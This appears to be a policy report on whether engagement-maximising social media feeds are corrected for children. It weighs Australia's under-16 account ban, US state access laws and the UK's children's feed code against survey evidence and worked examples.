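A ban on targeted advertising to minors affects the company's incentive to seek engagement. Suppose an hour of a child's scrolling brings in ten cents with targeted advertisements and six cents without. The company earns less from each child under the ban, but a second hour still brings in another six cents, and some managers might try to recover the loss with longer sessions. The ban need not reduce any factor in the identity. A ban on all advertising to minors would go further, since an extra minute would earn nothing directly, but the company would still benefit from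 a habit that lasted into adulthood.

The "not interested" button looks closest to a correction, because it lets users record a judgement that watch time can miss. De Toni and colleagues studied 7,601 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, who had each flagged at least one video in a month. These users had watched the flagged videos about as fully as the rest, so watch time alone would have given a ranking system little sign that the videos were unwanted.

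TikTok's "not interested" button can work well for someone who uses it persistently. Kaplan and colleagues copied the viewing history of an account interested in cooking into several new accounts, then had each respond to cooking videos differently. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 per cent for those that skipped it and 4.75 per cent for those that marked each cooking video "not interested". The last figure was not distinguishable from that for an account with no history. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and betting, some accounts went back to watching the topic after skipping it or using the button. The topic returned in 11 runs for accounts that had only skipped it and in 5 for those that had used the button.

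Few people use the "not interested" button that persistently. TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press, and more than 95 per cent of the Kuaishou users flagged fewer than 1 in 100 of the videos they saw. About 8 per cent were later shown a video they had already flagged. The TikTok accounts also behaved more simply than people do, since they never liked or commented on videos or followed anyone, and Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same results. Pressing the button gives the ranking formula new data but does not change the formula. If the company greatly increased the weight on predicted "not interested" taps for everyone, it would be changing the objective.

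A separate children's feed can meet the definition of a correction, because it changes the objective for users the service still serves. Suppose a company ranks the feed for under-16s by parents' ratings of quality, and harmful items fall from 2 an hour to 0.5. When the girl in the example turns sixteen, she moves to the main feed and the rate returns to 2. If the main feed earns more, the company also has a reason to move her there early or to check ages loosely. If she could keep the children's feed after her birthday, the protection would last as long as she chose to use it.

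### Where the categories blur

The line between a constraint and an objective is partly a matter of how engineers write the rule down. Instead of capping the share of unwanted posts at α, they can subtract a penalty from each post's score:

score = predicted engagement − μ × probability that the post is unwanted

In many optimisation problems, a suitable penalty weight μ produces the same result as a given ceiling α. X already applies penalties through negative weights on predicted reports and blocks, so its objective is not simply to maximise engagement. A penalty and a ceiling differ when conditions change. Once the share of unwanted posts is down to α, a system under a ceiling gains nothing by removing more of them, whereas under a penalty each remaining one still lowers the total score. A penalty therefore changes the objective, though only very slightly if μ is small.

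Access limits overlap with the other categories when a company can escape them. A conditional ban applies only to services that keep specified features, such as a personalised feed, so it works as a feed switch-off if a company removes those features and as an ordinary access limit otherwise. Even an unconditional ban might lead a company to redesign its feed, if losing young users cost it enough. The redesign would then be the correction, and the evidence for it would have to come from the ranking rather than the number of accounts closed.

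### Correction as a claim about deployed AI

The definition matters to a wider claim, that failures of deployed AI systems are noticed and corrected. Altman, who runs OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes this claim on the company's behalf in *Our principles* (2026). He writes that it will get some things wrong, but "we will learn quickly and course-correct". Feeds are a fair test of this, since Altman himself calls them "an example of misaligned AI" in *The Gentle Singularity* because they serve short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. An age limit that cuts exposures from 3,000 to 1,800 could easily be counted as a success for the claim, yet the 600 children who remain, and every adult, would have a feed with the same objective as before. The age limit would support a weaker claim, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also makes, that gradual release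 gives society time to adapt. This claim is weaker because people can adapt to a faulty system by keeping some users away from it, while the fault can remain for everyone else.

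## Account bans and age checks in Australia and the United States

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is the first national limit of its kind that researchers have had time to study. Their measurements replace some of the invented numbers in the exposure identity. American states have tried other limits on access, but courts have blocked many of them, so the American evidence is mostly about what the laws require and what judges have said.

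### What the Australian law requires

Australia's Parliament passed the Social Media Minimum Age Act in late 2024, and its main duty took effect on 10 December 2025. A company that provides an "age-restricted social media platform" must take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. A service meets this definition if a significant purpose of it is to let users interact, and if users can connect with one another and post material. The communications minister can add conditions or exempt services by rule.

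Companies have to assess for themselves whether they meet the definition, and a court decides any dispute. Before the ban began, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, named ten services that it thought met the definition: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Online games and standalone messaging apps are exempt, according to Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*, though a messaging app with social media features may not be.

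The Act does not prescribe a method of checking ages. In guidance summarized in its report *Early days, early insights* (2026), the eSafety Commissioner asked companies to find and remove existing under-age accounts, stop children from returning with a new account or a changed birth date, and offer fair appeals. The regulator also told them that asking users to state their own age is not enough. A company that failed to take reasonable steps initially risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and their parents face no penalty.

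### What a child can still see without an account

The duty covers accounts, so young people can still view some public content while logged out, as Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. When Reddit and a libertarian group challenged the law in the High Court, the government's lawyer called the burden on children's political speech modest, partly because children could see some content without an account, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government*.

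How much a guest sees depends on the service. One child in the regulator's survey wrote, "Now I can only view as a guest, which is limited," but YouTube plays most of its videos for guests and suggests others beside them. A ranking system has no account history for a guest, but it can still base its suggestions on what is popular, what is on the screen and what the same browser played earlier. The account duty restricts none of this. Guests also lose any content filter or time limit that a company attaches to teenagers' accounts. A child who borrows a parent's account gets recommendations based on that account's history, which soon includes what the child watches.

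The duty also does not require companies to change the ranking objective for people who keep their accounts. A company could comply in full by closing every under-age account, without changing its value model.

Design features may still matter in deciding which services the ban covers. Barnes and colleagues describe covered services as typically using algorithms to select content. According to HeadTopics' *Commonwealth defends teen social media ban in High Court against Reddit challenge*, government lawyers told the High Court that Reddit could build a children's version without harmful features such as algorithm-recommended content and endless scroll. If such a version would fall outside the ban, the Australian ban is partly conditional, and it would reward a company for removing recommendations from a children's service but not for ranking them by a better objective. Reddit argued that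 the government should ban the harmful features and leave the accounts alone. A separate bill on a digital duty of care would deal with recommendation algorithms directly. It had passed the lower house in October, according to 정 and 신 (2026) in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*.

### The regulator's three-month evaluation

The eSafety Commissioner is evaluating the ban over two years, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. In November and December 2025, it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, along with one parent of each. It surveyed 1,021 of these pairs again in March and April 2026, and the main results cover the 803 children who were still under 16. Both columns below describe these 803 children.

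| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a covered service | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a covered service in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use (children who had used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |
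| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

The share of children with an account fell by more than ten percentage points, and the share using a covered service fell by less than five. The difference comes mostly from children who lost their accounts but kept using the services. About 13 per cent of all children had an account before the ban and none afterwards. Most of these (10 per cent of all children) still used a covered service without an account of their own, and the other 3 per cent stopped. Another 37 per cent of all children had an account both times, so about seven in ten of the original account holders still had one.

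YouTube is the clearest example. The share of children with their own YouTube account fell from 33.2 to 23.3 per cent, but the share using YouTube fell only from 78.0 to 73.6 per cent, which the evaluation did not find statistically significant. The difference between the two, the share who watched without their own account, rose from about 45 to 50 per cent. On TikTok, the equivalent share rose from just under 8 to 13 per cent. Snapchat, which is harder to use without an account, was the only covered service whose use fell significantly, from 31.5 to 27.9 per cent.

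The evaluation also asked the 357 children who still had and used accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one answer.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of these children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They got round the check another way, such as with make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
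| A parent helped them get round it | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which can hide the country they are in | 7.4% |

Most children had therefore not needed much ingenuity. The regulator is evaluating a law it enforces, so it may have an interest in blaming the platforms, but Barnes and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own survey. About two-thirds of under-16s who used services covered by the law had faced an age check, most commonly a request to state their age.

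The increases in messaging, gaming and Pinterest use may be signs that children moved to other services. The share using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as covered, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent. Reddit and the streaming service Kick also gained young users, although both were on the regulator's list. Messaging increased only among girls, who were using social media as often as before. More messaging does not necessarily mean more harm, but bullying in private messages can happen without a ranking system, so a move from feeds to messages could reduce the risk from ranking and increase the risk of bullying.

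The fall in parental awareness is harder to explain. It appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. Some parents may have assumed that the ban had worked, and some children may have had a new reason to hide that they were watching. In either case, parents who don't know that their child is watching are less able to help when the child sees something upsetting.

Some changes count in the law's favour. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent. If children join mainly because their friends have joined, changes like these could reduce use further, even if age checks improve only slowly.

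All these comparisons are between the same children before and after the ban, with no similar group that wasn't subject to it. The children were several months older at the second survey, and older children generally use social media more, so the ban may have reduced use somewhat more than the table shows. The second survey was also in a new school year, which could have affected messaging or gaming regardless of the law.

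The evaluation has not yet reported what children saw online, which matters for judging harm. At three months, most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or in problematic use, meaning trouble controlling their time online. Wider questions about online harms were left for the six-month survey. The first survey had no question about hours spent on social media, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the later averages of 2 hours 9 minutes on a school day and 3 hours 58 minutes on a weekend day. Children reported using social media about as often as before.

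Later surveys will fill some of these gaps, but they are likely to lose many participants. *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), a technical report by the Social Research Centre, which ran the survey, reports that 475 of the 1,021 pairs came from a panel that recruits people at random and the other 546 from a commercial panel that does not. After two years the centre expects to retain 78 per cent of the random panel but only 8 per cent of the commercial one, so the long-term results will rest on far fewer families than the original 4,121.

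### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

Barnes and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the law from everything else that changed in those months. They recruited 436 Australians aged 12 to 16 before the ban and surveyed 408 of them again about three months after it began. They used regression discontinuity, which compares people just below an age limit with people just above it. A teenager a few weeks short of 16 is much like one who turned 16 a few weeks ago, except that the ban covers only the younger one, so if the ban works, social media use should jump at 16.

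The researchers fitted one line to the relationship between age and use below 16 and another above it, giving most weight to the teenagers closest to their birthdays. The effect of the law is the gap between the two lines at exactly 16:

effect at 16 = predicted use just over 16 − predicted use just under 16

They found no clear gap. The estimate for the probability of using social media every day was −5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −92 to +83. For time per day, they compared changes since the first survey on a scale from 0 to 6 whose middle steps are an hour apart. The estimate was −0.35, with an interval from −1.65 to +0.96.

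An interval from −92 to +83 points is compatible with almost any effect, including a very large reduction in use. The interval is this wide because, although 408 people answered the second survey, the estimate for daily use came from only 49 teenagers just below 16 and 38 just above.

When they planned the study, the researchers calculated that about 450 participants would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a very large gap at the threshold, with daily use simulated at 90 per cent just below 16 and 45 per cent just above. A working ban would produce the opposite pattern, but the test looked for gaps in either direction, so the study was sized to detect a halving of daily use. The regulator's survey suggests that early changes were far smaller, and this study had little chance of detecting a fall of five or ten points. The final interval is so wide that even a 45-point gap lies well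 inside it.

The timing also made an effect harder to find. The estimate for daily use used data from teenagers within about 225 days of their sixteenth birthday, and the second survey came roughly three months after the ban began. Some of those just over 16 in that survey had therefore been under 16 when the ban started. If they lost their accounts in December and had not yet returned, daily use among those just over 16 would have been lower, and the gap between them and those just under 16 smaller. Face-based age checks are also least reliable for people near 16, so the estimate covered the teenagers the checks were most likely to miss. The ban could have affected 12-year-olds differently.

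The simple averages are more favourable to the law than the main result. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. If daily use would have risen as much in the younger group without the ban, the ban reduced it by 18 percentage points. But the older group had only about 100 members, and 16-year-olds may increase their use for reasons that don't apply to 14-year-olds. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use hardly changed, going from 51 to 49 per cent. The researchers recruited families through their own contacts and advertisements, and two-thirds of the sample lived in New South Wales.

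The study's findings on other activities partly match the regulator's. More participants reported an increase than a decrease in their use of messaging apps, and the same was true of outdoor play. Both results include people over 16, to whom the ban does not apply, so they are weak evidence that the law caused either change.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the study. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward concluded that "a simple ban is ineffective". The Age Verification Providers Association argued in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that social media companies had barely switched on their age checks, so nobody had yet tested the law properly. The association represents companies that sell age checks, but the evidence supports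 its claim that the checks were barely in use. The study gives little reason to think the ban had transformed teenagers' habits within three months, and it cannot show what a well-enforced ban would do. The researchers asked for longer evaluation, and one of them, Professor Wolfenden, warned in the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) that effects on wellbeing in particular take time to emerge.

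### Enforcement since March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the regulator published its first compliance update and began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety* lists some of the practices the regulator criticized. Companies had let children repeat the same age check until it classed them as 16 or older. They had also invited 14- and 15-year-olds who had already given their real ages to take a face-based check, which replaced some of those correct ages with wrong ones. Such checks are known to make more errors near 16.

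The number of accounts closed is a poor measure of how many children have left social media. Companies had closed more than 5 million accounts by June, according to government figures reported in AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the protocol for the regulator's evaluation, had estimated that the closures would affect about 1.19 million young people. That would be more than four closed accounts for each of them, yet most account holders in the survey still had at least one. Many children have accounts on several services, or more than one on the same service, and some open new ones after a closure.

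In September Parliament gave the regulator the power to demand documents from companies and question their current and former employees. It also doubled the maximum fine, to A$99 million according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*, or A$109.2 million according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. Australian law sets such fines in penalty units, and a rise in the value of a unit would explain the difference.

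Communications minister Anika Wells said in October that she expected the regulator to take all five platforms to the Federal Court. A few days earlier, she had said, "The law is not failing – platforms are failing to comply with the law." The government's own lawyer, however, told the High Court on 4 November that it was unclear whether the low compliance came from weaknesses in the age-check technology or from companies' failure to use it. The judges had not set a date for their ruling when the hearing ended, and the government was still preparing its enforcement case.

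There is no evidence yet on the effect of stricter enforcement. The regulator ran its six-month survey in June and July 2026 and scheduled the next for November and December, while Barnes and colleagues planned a second follow-up for December. Press accounts from November, including the one by 정 and 신, still relied on the three-month figures. Those figures predate the larger fines and the new investigative powers, so they may not reflect how the law works now.

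### What full enforcement would change

Total exposure to harmful items is the number of users multiplied by the average hours per user and the number of harmful items seen per hour. The three-month figures cover only the number of users. Of every 1,000 children aged 10 to 15, about 859 used a covered service before the ban and 815 did afterwards. If those who stayed spent as much time there and saw harmful items at the same rate, total exposures on these services fell by about 5 per cent. Both conditions are assumptions, because the evaluation did not compare hours and has not yet reported the rate.

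The behaviour of children who have already lost their accounts gives a rough estimate of the effect of a much stricter regime. About 3 in 13 of them stopped using covered services. If companies had closed every account belonging to the 524 children in each 1,000 who originally had one, and all 524 had reacted in the same proportions, about 121 would have stopped and 403 would have kept watching as guests or through someone else's account. Adding the 335 who already watched without an account gives 738 users in each 1,000 children.

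| For every 1,000 children aged 10 to 15 | Children using a covered service | Exposures (before the ban = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 859 | 100 |
| Three months after | 815 | 95 |
| Every account closed, hours unchanged | 738 | 86 |
| Every account closed, those who lose one halve their hours | 738 | 62 |
| No viewing at all, with or without an account | 0 | 0 |

Only the user numbers in the first two rows come from the survey. The calculation assumes all users spend equal time, though account holders probably spend more, and the proportion who stopped is based on only about a hundred children. Still, the gap between the last two rows is large enough to matter whatever the exact figures. Companies could meet a duty to close accounts while many children kept watching recommended videos. Preventing this would require age checks for viewing, which would affect every adult who now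 watches without logging in.

Enforcement could also change how much time children spend on the platforms and how often they see harmful items, neither of which anyone has measured. Losing an account removes notifications and the stored history that helps a feed return to a subject, so both could fall. But a child who watches without an account also loses the filters on teenage accounts, and might see more harmful items. The six-month survey may help to settle this if it reports separately on children with accounts, children who watch without them and children who have stopped.

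The ranking objective would be unchanged even in the last row of the table. Weak enforcement explains why the ban has prevented so few exposures so far, but not why the feed still ranks for engagement.

### Four kinds of access law in the United States

All fifty American states have introduced measures to limit or regulate minors' access to social media and other online services, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026), and many of these measures have met legal obstacles or lost in court. The First Amendment protects the speech of companies and minors as well as adults, so judges ask whether a law restricts more speech than it needs to, and the answer has depended heavily on the type of law.

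Age checks for pornography have the firmest legal basis. A 2023 Texas law requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, sued the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that checking adults' ages burdens adult speech only incidentally. That reasoning is harder to apply to social media, because minors have a right to see most of what a feed contains. The Texas law also regulates only entry to a site and doesn't affect the order in which the site shows its videos.

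Minimum ages and parental consent requirements are the closest American equivalent to the Australian ban. Florida's HB 3, passed in 2024, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on covered platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A federal judge blocked the law in June 2025, but that November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce it while the challenge to its constitutionality continued.

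Florida's definition of a covered platform depends partly on design. A platform is covered only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- Users can upload content or see other users' content or activity.
- At least 10 per cent of its daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more a day on it.
- It uses algorithms that analyse data about users to select content for them.
- It has at least one listed "addictive feature": infinite scroll, push notifications, visible counts of reactions such as likes, autoplay or live-streaming.

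HB 3 is therefore a conditional ban. A company could avoid it by removing every listed feature, without changing its ranking. It could also avoid the ban by no longer using user data to select content, which would amount to a feed switch-off.

Changing the ranking objective would not by itself take a platform outside the law. A feed that ranked posts by users' survey answers about what was worth their time would still meet the third condition, because it would analyse data about users to select content, as a feed built to maximize watch time does. The two-hour condition gives a company one indirect reason to change the objective. If a better objective shortened visits enough to bring the share of heavy young users below 10 per cent, the platform would no longer be covered. A daily cap for teenagers or a loss of popularity could have the same effect with no change to the ranking.

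**Daily time caps** let children keep their accounts. Virginia's SB 854 sets a one-hour limit for users under 16, requires platforms to determine who those users are, and lets parents change the limit. A ruling blocked the law in February 2026, less than two months after its 1 January start date, so there is little evidence from Virginia about how a mandatory cap affects children. The cap applies to each service separately, so a teenager with four apps could still scroll for four hours a day.

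**App-store checks** move the duty to check ages from individual platforms to the companies that distribute apps, mainly Apple and Google. Texas's SB 2420 requires an app store to establish every user's age group, share it with app developers, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get that parent's consent for each download or purchase. One check could then serve many apps, and a child could not get past it by typing a false birth date into each of them, but it would miss a child who opened the same service in a web browser. The law covers nearly all apps, including those for news and books. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and compared it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door.

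The four types of law have different prospects in court, but none requires a platform to change its feed's ranking objective. An age signal from an app store could support such a requirement, since a company would then know which users were entitled to a different feed. The Texas law requires only the signal and the parent's consent.

### Bans in other countries

Other governments have followed Australia without waiting for longer-term results. In June 2026 the United Kingdom announced a similar ban for under-16s with some additional restrictions, as Barnes and colleagues note. It plans to introduce the limits in spring 2027, according to Biometric Update's *New data on age check circumvention helps build case for platform accountability*. France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15, but that law is blocked. Turkey's rules date from November 2026, and Spain, Denmark, Poland,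 Slovenia and Malaysia were considering similar limits by mid-2026.

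## The UK duty to filter children's feeds

The United Kingdom plans to ban under-16s from the main platforms in 2027, but its law already specifies what companies should keep out of children's feeds. Since 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required services that children are likely to use to protect under-18s from several kinds of harmful content. The *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* sets out what Ofcom, the communications regulator, expects companies to do, including how their recommender systems should treat this content.

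The code's measures are recommendations, but a company that adopts them counts as complying with the duties they cover. A company can use other methods if it records them and how it thinks they meet the duties.

### What the code asks of a feed

The Act sorts harmful content into tiers, and the code treats each tier differently.

| Tier | Kinds of content | What the feed should do | Services covered |
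|---|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography, suicide, self-harm, eating disorders | Leave it out | Those at medium or high risk of at least one kind |
| Priority | Abuse and hatred, violence, dangerous stunts, harmful substances | Leave it out or give it low prominence | Those at medium or high risk of at least one kind |
| Priority | Bullying | No feed measure | None |
| Non-designated | Other harmful kinds, such as body stigma and depression content | Leave it out or give it low prominence | Those whose own risk assessment has identified a risk |

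These measures apply to services of any size if children can use their recommender systems. The code deals with bullying through moderation and tools such as account blocking and the option to turn off comments.

The feed measures cover any post that the available information indicates is "potentially" of a listed kind, so a company does not need proof that the post is harmful. That information includes tags, the uploader's record, and users' reports. *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that Ofcom tightened this part of the code before publishing the final version. A senior Ofcom official said that companies had to go beyond content already flagged as harmful and take a "precautionary" approach. If a moderator later reviews a post and clears it, the feed can treat it normally again.

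A further measure covers services with more than 7 million monthly UK users and a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content, not counting bullying. These services should let children give negative feedback on recommended posts. A post that gets this feedback should disappear from that child's feed, and similar posts should become less likely to appear. Other users should not be able to see who gave the feedback.

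The code's definition of a content recommender system lists "predicted engagement" among the factors that such a system may use. None of the feed measures calls for a company to stop using predicted engagement or give it less weight.

### Where the filter sits in the ranking

The code describes results, so companies can choose how to build the filter. A typical design would add a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a post belongs to a listed category. It would then remove or demote the posts the classifier flags and order the rest as before.

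In an invented example, a system ranks five videos for a feed. If the feed is a child's, the system removes videos that probably contain eating-disorder content and cuts the scores of those that probably contain violence to a quarter.

| Video | Engagement score | Classifier's result | Score in a child's feed | Adult's order | Child's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dieting tips | 0.90 | Eating disorder | Removed | 1 | – |
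| Street fight | 0.80 | Violence | 0.20 | 2 | 4 |
| Stranger's monologue about loneliness | 0.70 | Nothing found | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |
| Football goals | 0.60 | Nothing found | 0.60 | 4 | 2 |
| School friend's photo | 0.30 | Nothing found | 0.30 | 5 | 3 |

The filter has removed the dieting tips and moved the fight video to the bottom, as the code requires. The monologue has moved from third place to first because it has the highest predicted engagement of the videos whose scores the filter left unchanged. When the filter removes or demotes a post, the post with the next highest predicted engagement takes its place.

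The filter fails all three tests for a correction because the value model keeps its objective, the protection can end at 18, and the company still earns more when a visit is longer.

The feedback measure goes further into the ranking, because a child's negative feedback should affect what appears next. A company could do this with a negative weight in the value model, as X does for predicted "not interested" taps. But the code does not say how large the effect should be, and the measure depends on children pressing the button. One 12-year-old girl told researchers for Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) that sad videos "go away" when she presses it. Only 15 per cent of children who had seen something harmful had responded with a control of this kind, while 47 per cent had ignored it or scrolled past.

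The Independent's *Encountering violent online content starts at primary school* reports that, in research for Ofcom before the duties began, children worried that stopping to report a harmful post would bring them more like it. That could happen on a feed that ranks by viewing time, so some children have had a good reason to scroll past.

### What a filter misses

Classifiers miss some harmful videos and flag some harmless ones. If 1 per cent of a million videos promote eating disorders, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will remove 9,000 harmful videos and 19,800 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones might be advice on recovery. The 1,000 harmful videos it misses stay in the pool and will rank higher for anyone whose history suggests an interest in them.

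If the ranking is 20 times as likely to choose a harmful video as a harmless one for a particular girl, she will see about 34 harmful videos in her next 200 without the filter and about 4 with it. If the classifier catches only half of the harmful videos, she will see about 19. An accurate filter can therefore prevent much of the exposure without changing the objective, but an objective that favours harmful videos makes each one the classifier misses more likely to be shown.

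People who post harmful material also try to avoid detection. UA.News' *Ofcom finds no reduction in share of children seeing harmful content*, relaying a report in The Guardian, describes misogynistic posts that use distorted hashtags and coded wording, and says boys who watch motivational videos can move quickly to such posts. A filter might catch the misogynistic posts, but the motivational videos would not contain anything for it to remove.

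Other harm comes from the volume of similar posts. Sixty videos about loneliness in an evening might harm a teenager even if one would not. A classifier that judges each post separately would pass all sixty. The Act's duty to protect children from listed kinds of content applies only where the risk comes from the nature of the content "rather than the fact of its dissemination". Research by Ipsos UK and Tonic, which The Independent's article also covers, suggests that repetition matters even for material a filter should catch. Young people who had seen suicide, self-harm and eating-disorder content said that frequent exposure had helped to normalise it.

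In October 2026 Ofcom recommended that the government classify body stigma and depression content as priority content. This would close a gap, since services currently have to deal with these kinds of content only if they have found them. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) warns that such harms depend on context and may need more human moderation. The change would add to the list of posts to remove, but it would not limit how many similar, permitted posts a child sees in a row.

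Compulsive use would continue even with a perfect filter. Ofcom used software to track the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and reports that they averaged 1 hour 59 minutes a day on social media and video services. In interviews, children who had stayed online longer than they meant to mentioned infinite scroll, autoplay and streaks, as did their parents. A ten-year-old boy described scrolling from lunchtime until almost dinner. If the filter removes a harmful video and the feed replaces it with a more gripping harmless one, his session may get longer.

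### Which users are children

Because a service may not know which users are children, the code's feed measures apply to every UK user except those whom a "highly effective" age check has found to be adults. Entering a date of birth does not count. A service that allows one of the listed kinds of content and is at sufficient risk of it should use these checks to decide whose feed to filter. A service that bans the content could filter everyone's feed instead, and the protection would continue after a user turns 18.

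Age checks have become far more common since the duties began. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted over 69 million completed checks across 32 services between July and December 2025, a 23-fold increase on the previous six months. The sample included pornography and dating services as well as social media, so the total does not measure how many children now get a filtered feed.

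Surveys of children show a more modest change. The share of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile who remembered being asked to prove their age rose from 41 per cent in July 2025 to 51 per cent in January 2026. Many of those asked only had to state their age. The share who had encountered a stronger check, such as a face scan, rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

Ofcom says that some of the services children use most rely on age inference, which estimates a user's age from their activity. Children would not notice these checks, so the surveys miss them. Ofcom's guidance does not list age inference as capable of being highly effective. The regulator has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and thinks they may have failed to identify large numbers of children. It wants services to replace or supplement them unless the services can show with reliable evidence that the systems work.

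When a service mistakes a child for an adult, the child gets the adult feed, however good the filter is. If a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful posts but the service treats 30 per cent of its child users as adults, the filter catches only 63 per cent of the harmful posts that would otherwise reach children (0.9 × 0.7), assuming each child would have seen the same number of them.

This gap is also becoming harder to measure. Ofcom used to survey how many children had profiles that overstated their age, but it has cancelled the latest round because the method is "no longer feasible", according to its announcement of *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*.

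### Children's exposure before and after July 2025

Ofcom's main evidence on whether the duties are working comes from its Children's Online Safety Tracker, an online survey that recruits children through their parents. In March and April 2025, 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 answered questions about harmful content, and 1,625 did so in November and December. They read a list of up to 20 kinds of content and marked those they had seen or heard online in the past four weeks. Ofcom published a comparison of the two rounds in May 2026.

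| Children aged 11 to 17 | Before the duties | About four months after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| Saw primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Saw bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Saw something inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |
| Were always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age | 81% | 74% |
| Met the harmful item while scrolling their feed* | 37% | 35% |
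| Met the harmful item in comments* | 14% | 21% |

*Children who had seen harmful content and answered questions about one particular item.

With samples of this size, chance could produce a difference of about three percentage points in the first two rows. The tracker therefore provides no evidence that fewer children saw harmful content. The fall in upsetting experiences is encouraging. Ofcom thinks it may reflect a decline in the worst material, but warns that children may not remember accurately how they felt. Fewer children said that what they saw suited their age.

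Feeds were the most common route to harmful content in both surveys, but accounted for only about a third of the items. The share was higher on TikTok (57 per cent) and Instagram (51 per cent) than on Snapchat (32 per cent) or YouTube (24 per cent). On Facebook, comments were a more common route than feeds.

The October 2026 review extended the period to nine months and reached the same conclusion. Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* quotes the review's finding of "no significant change in the proportion of children encountering harmful content", which Ofcom called "concerning". In the previous four weeks, 14 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds had seen suicide or self-harm content, 23 per cent eating-disorder content and 49 per cent hateful content. The review also found no new evidence that such content had become more or less harmful to children.

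SocialMag's *Réseaux sociaux : le Royaume-Uni veut mieux protéger les adolescents* points out that the review did not audit each platform's compliance or test each measure. One company may have filtered its feeds well while another did nothing, and the national total would combine their results.

### Replies from the platforms and from Ofcom

In March 2026 Ofcom publicly demanded safer feeds from the platforms that children use most and gave them until the end of April to explain their plans. Quinn reports in *TikTok and YouTube ‘not making websites safer for children’* that the two platforms made no significant commitments and maintained that their feeds were "already safe for children". Bir (2026) reports in *TikTok, YouTube 'still not safe enough' for children, warns UK watchdog* that Ofcom answered that its evidence suggested otherwise.

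A TikTok spokesperson said it was very disappointing that Ofcom had not acknowledged recent improvements such as limits on messaging for under-16s (Shah, 2026, *Ofcom warns TikTok and YouTube remain unsafe for children*). Those limits concern contact between users, which a feed filter does not affect. YouTube said it provides industry-leading, age-appropriate experiences.

The tracker supports YouTube's claim more than TikTok's. Among children who had seen primary priority content, the share who had seen it on YouTube fell from 32 to 25 per cent, and Facebook's share fell from 30 to 23 per cent. TikTok's share rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Changes in how much children use each service could explain part of these movements. Even at 25 per cent, YouTube is still far from leaving such content out of children's feeds.

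The October review also found reductions on some services, including YouTube, Facebook and Pinterest, according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*. Ofcom noted that its data did not cover the period since the spring, when it increased the pressure on companies. The data would therefore miss any changes they made in response. Meta has since promised to extend some, but not all, of its sensitive-content controls, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*.

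In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok was meeting its duties to protect children from harmful content, including how it distinguishes children from adults. The investigation does not establish a breach, but a finding that TikTok had failed to filter children's feeds, or had given many children the adult version, would help explain the tracker's results for TikTok.

### Why exposure did not fall

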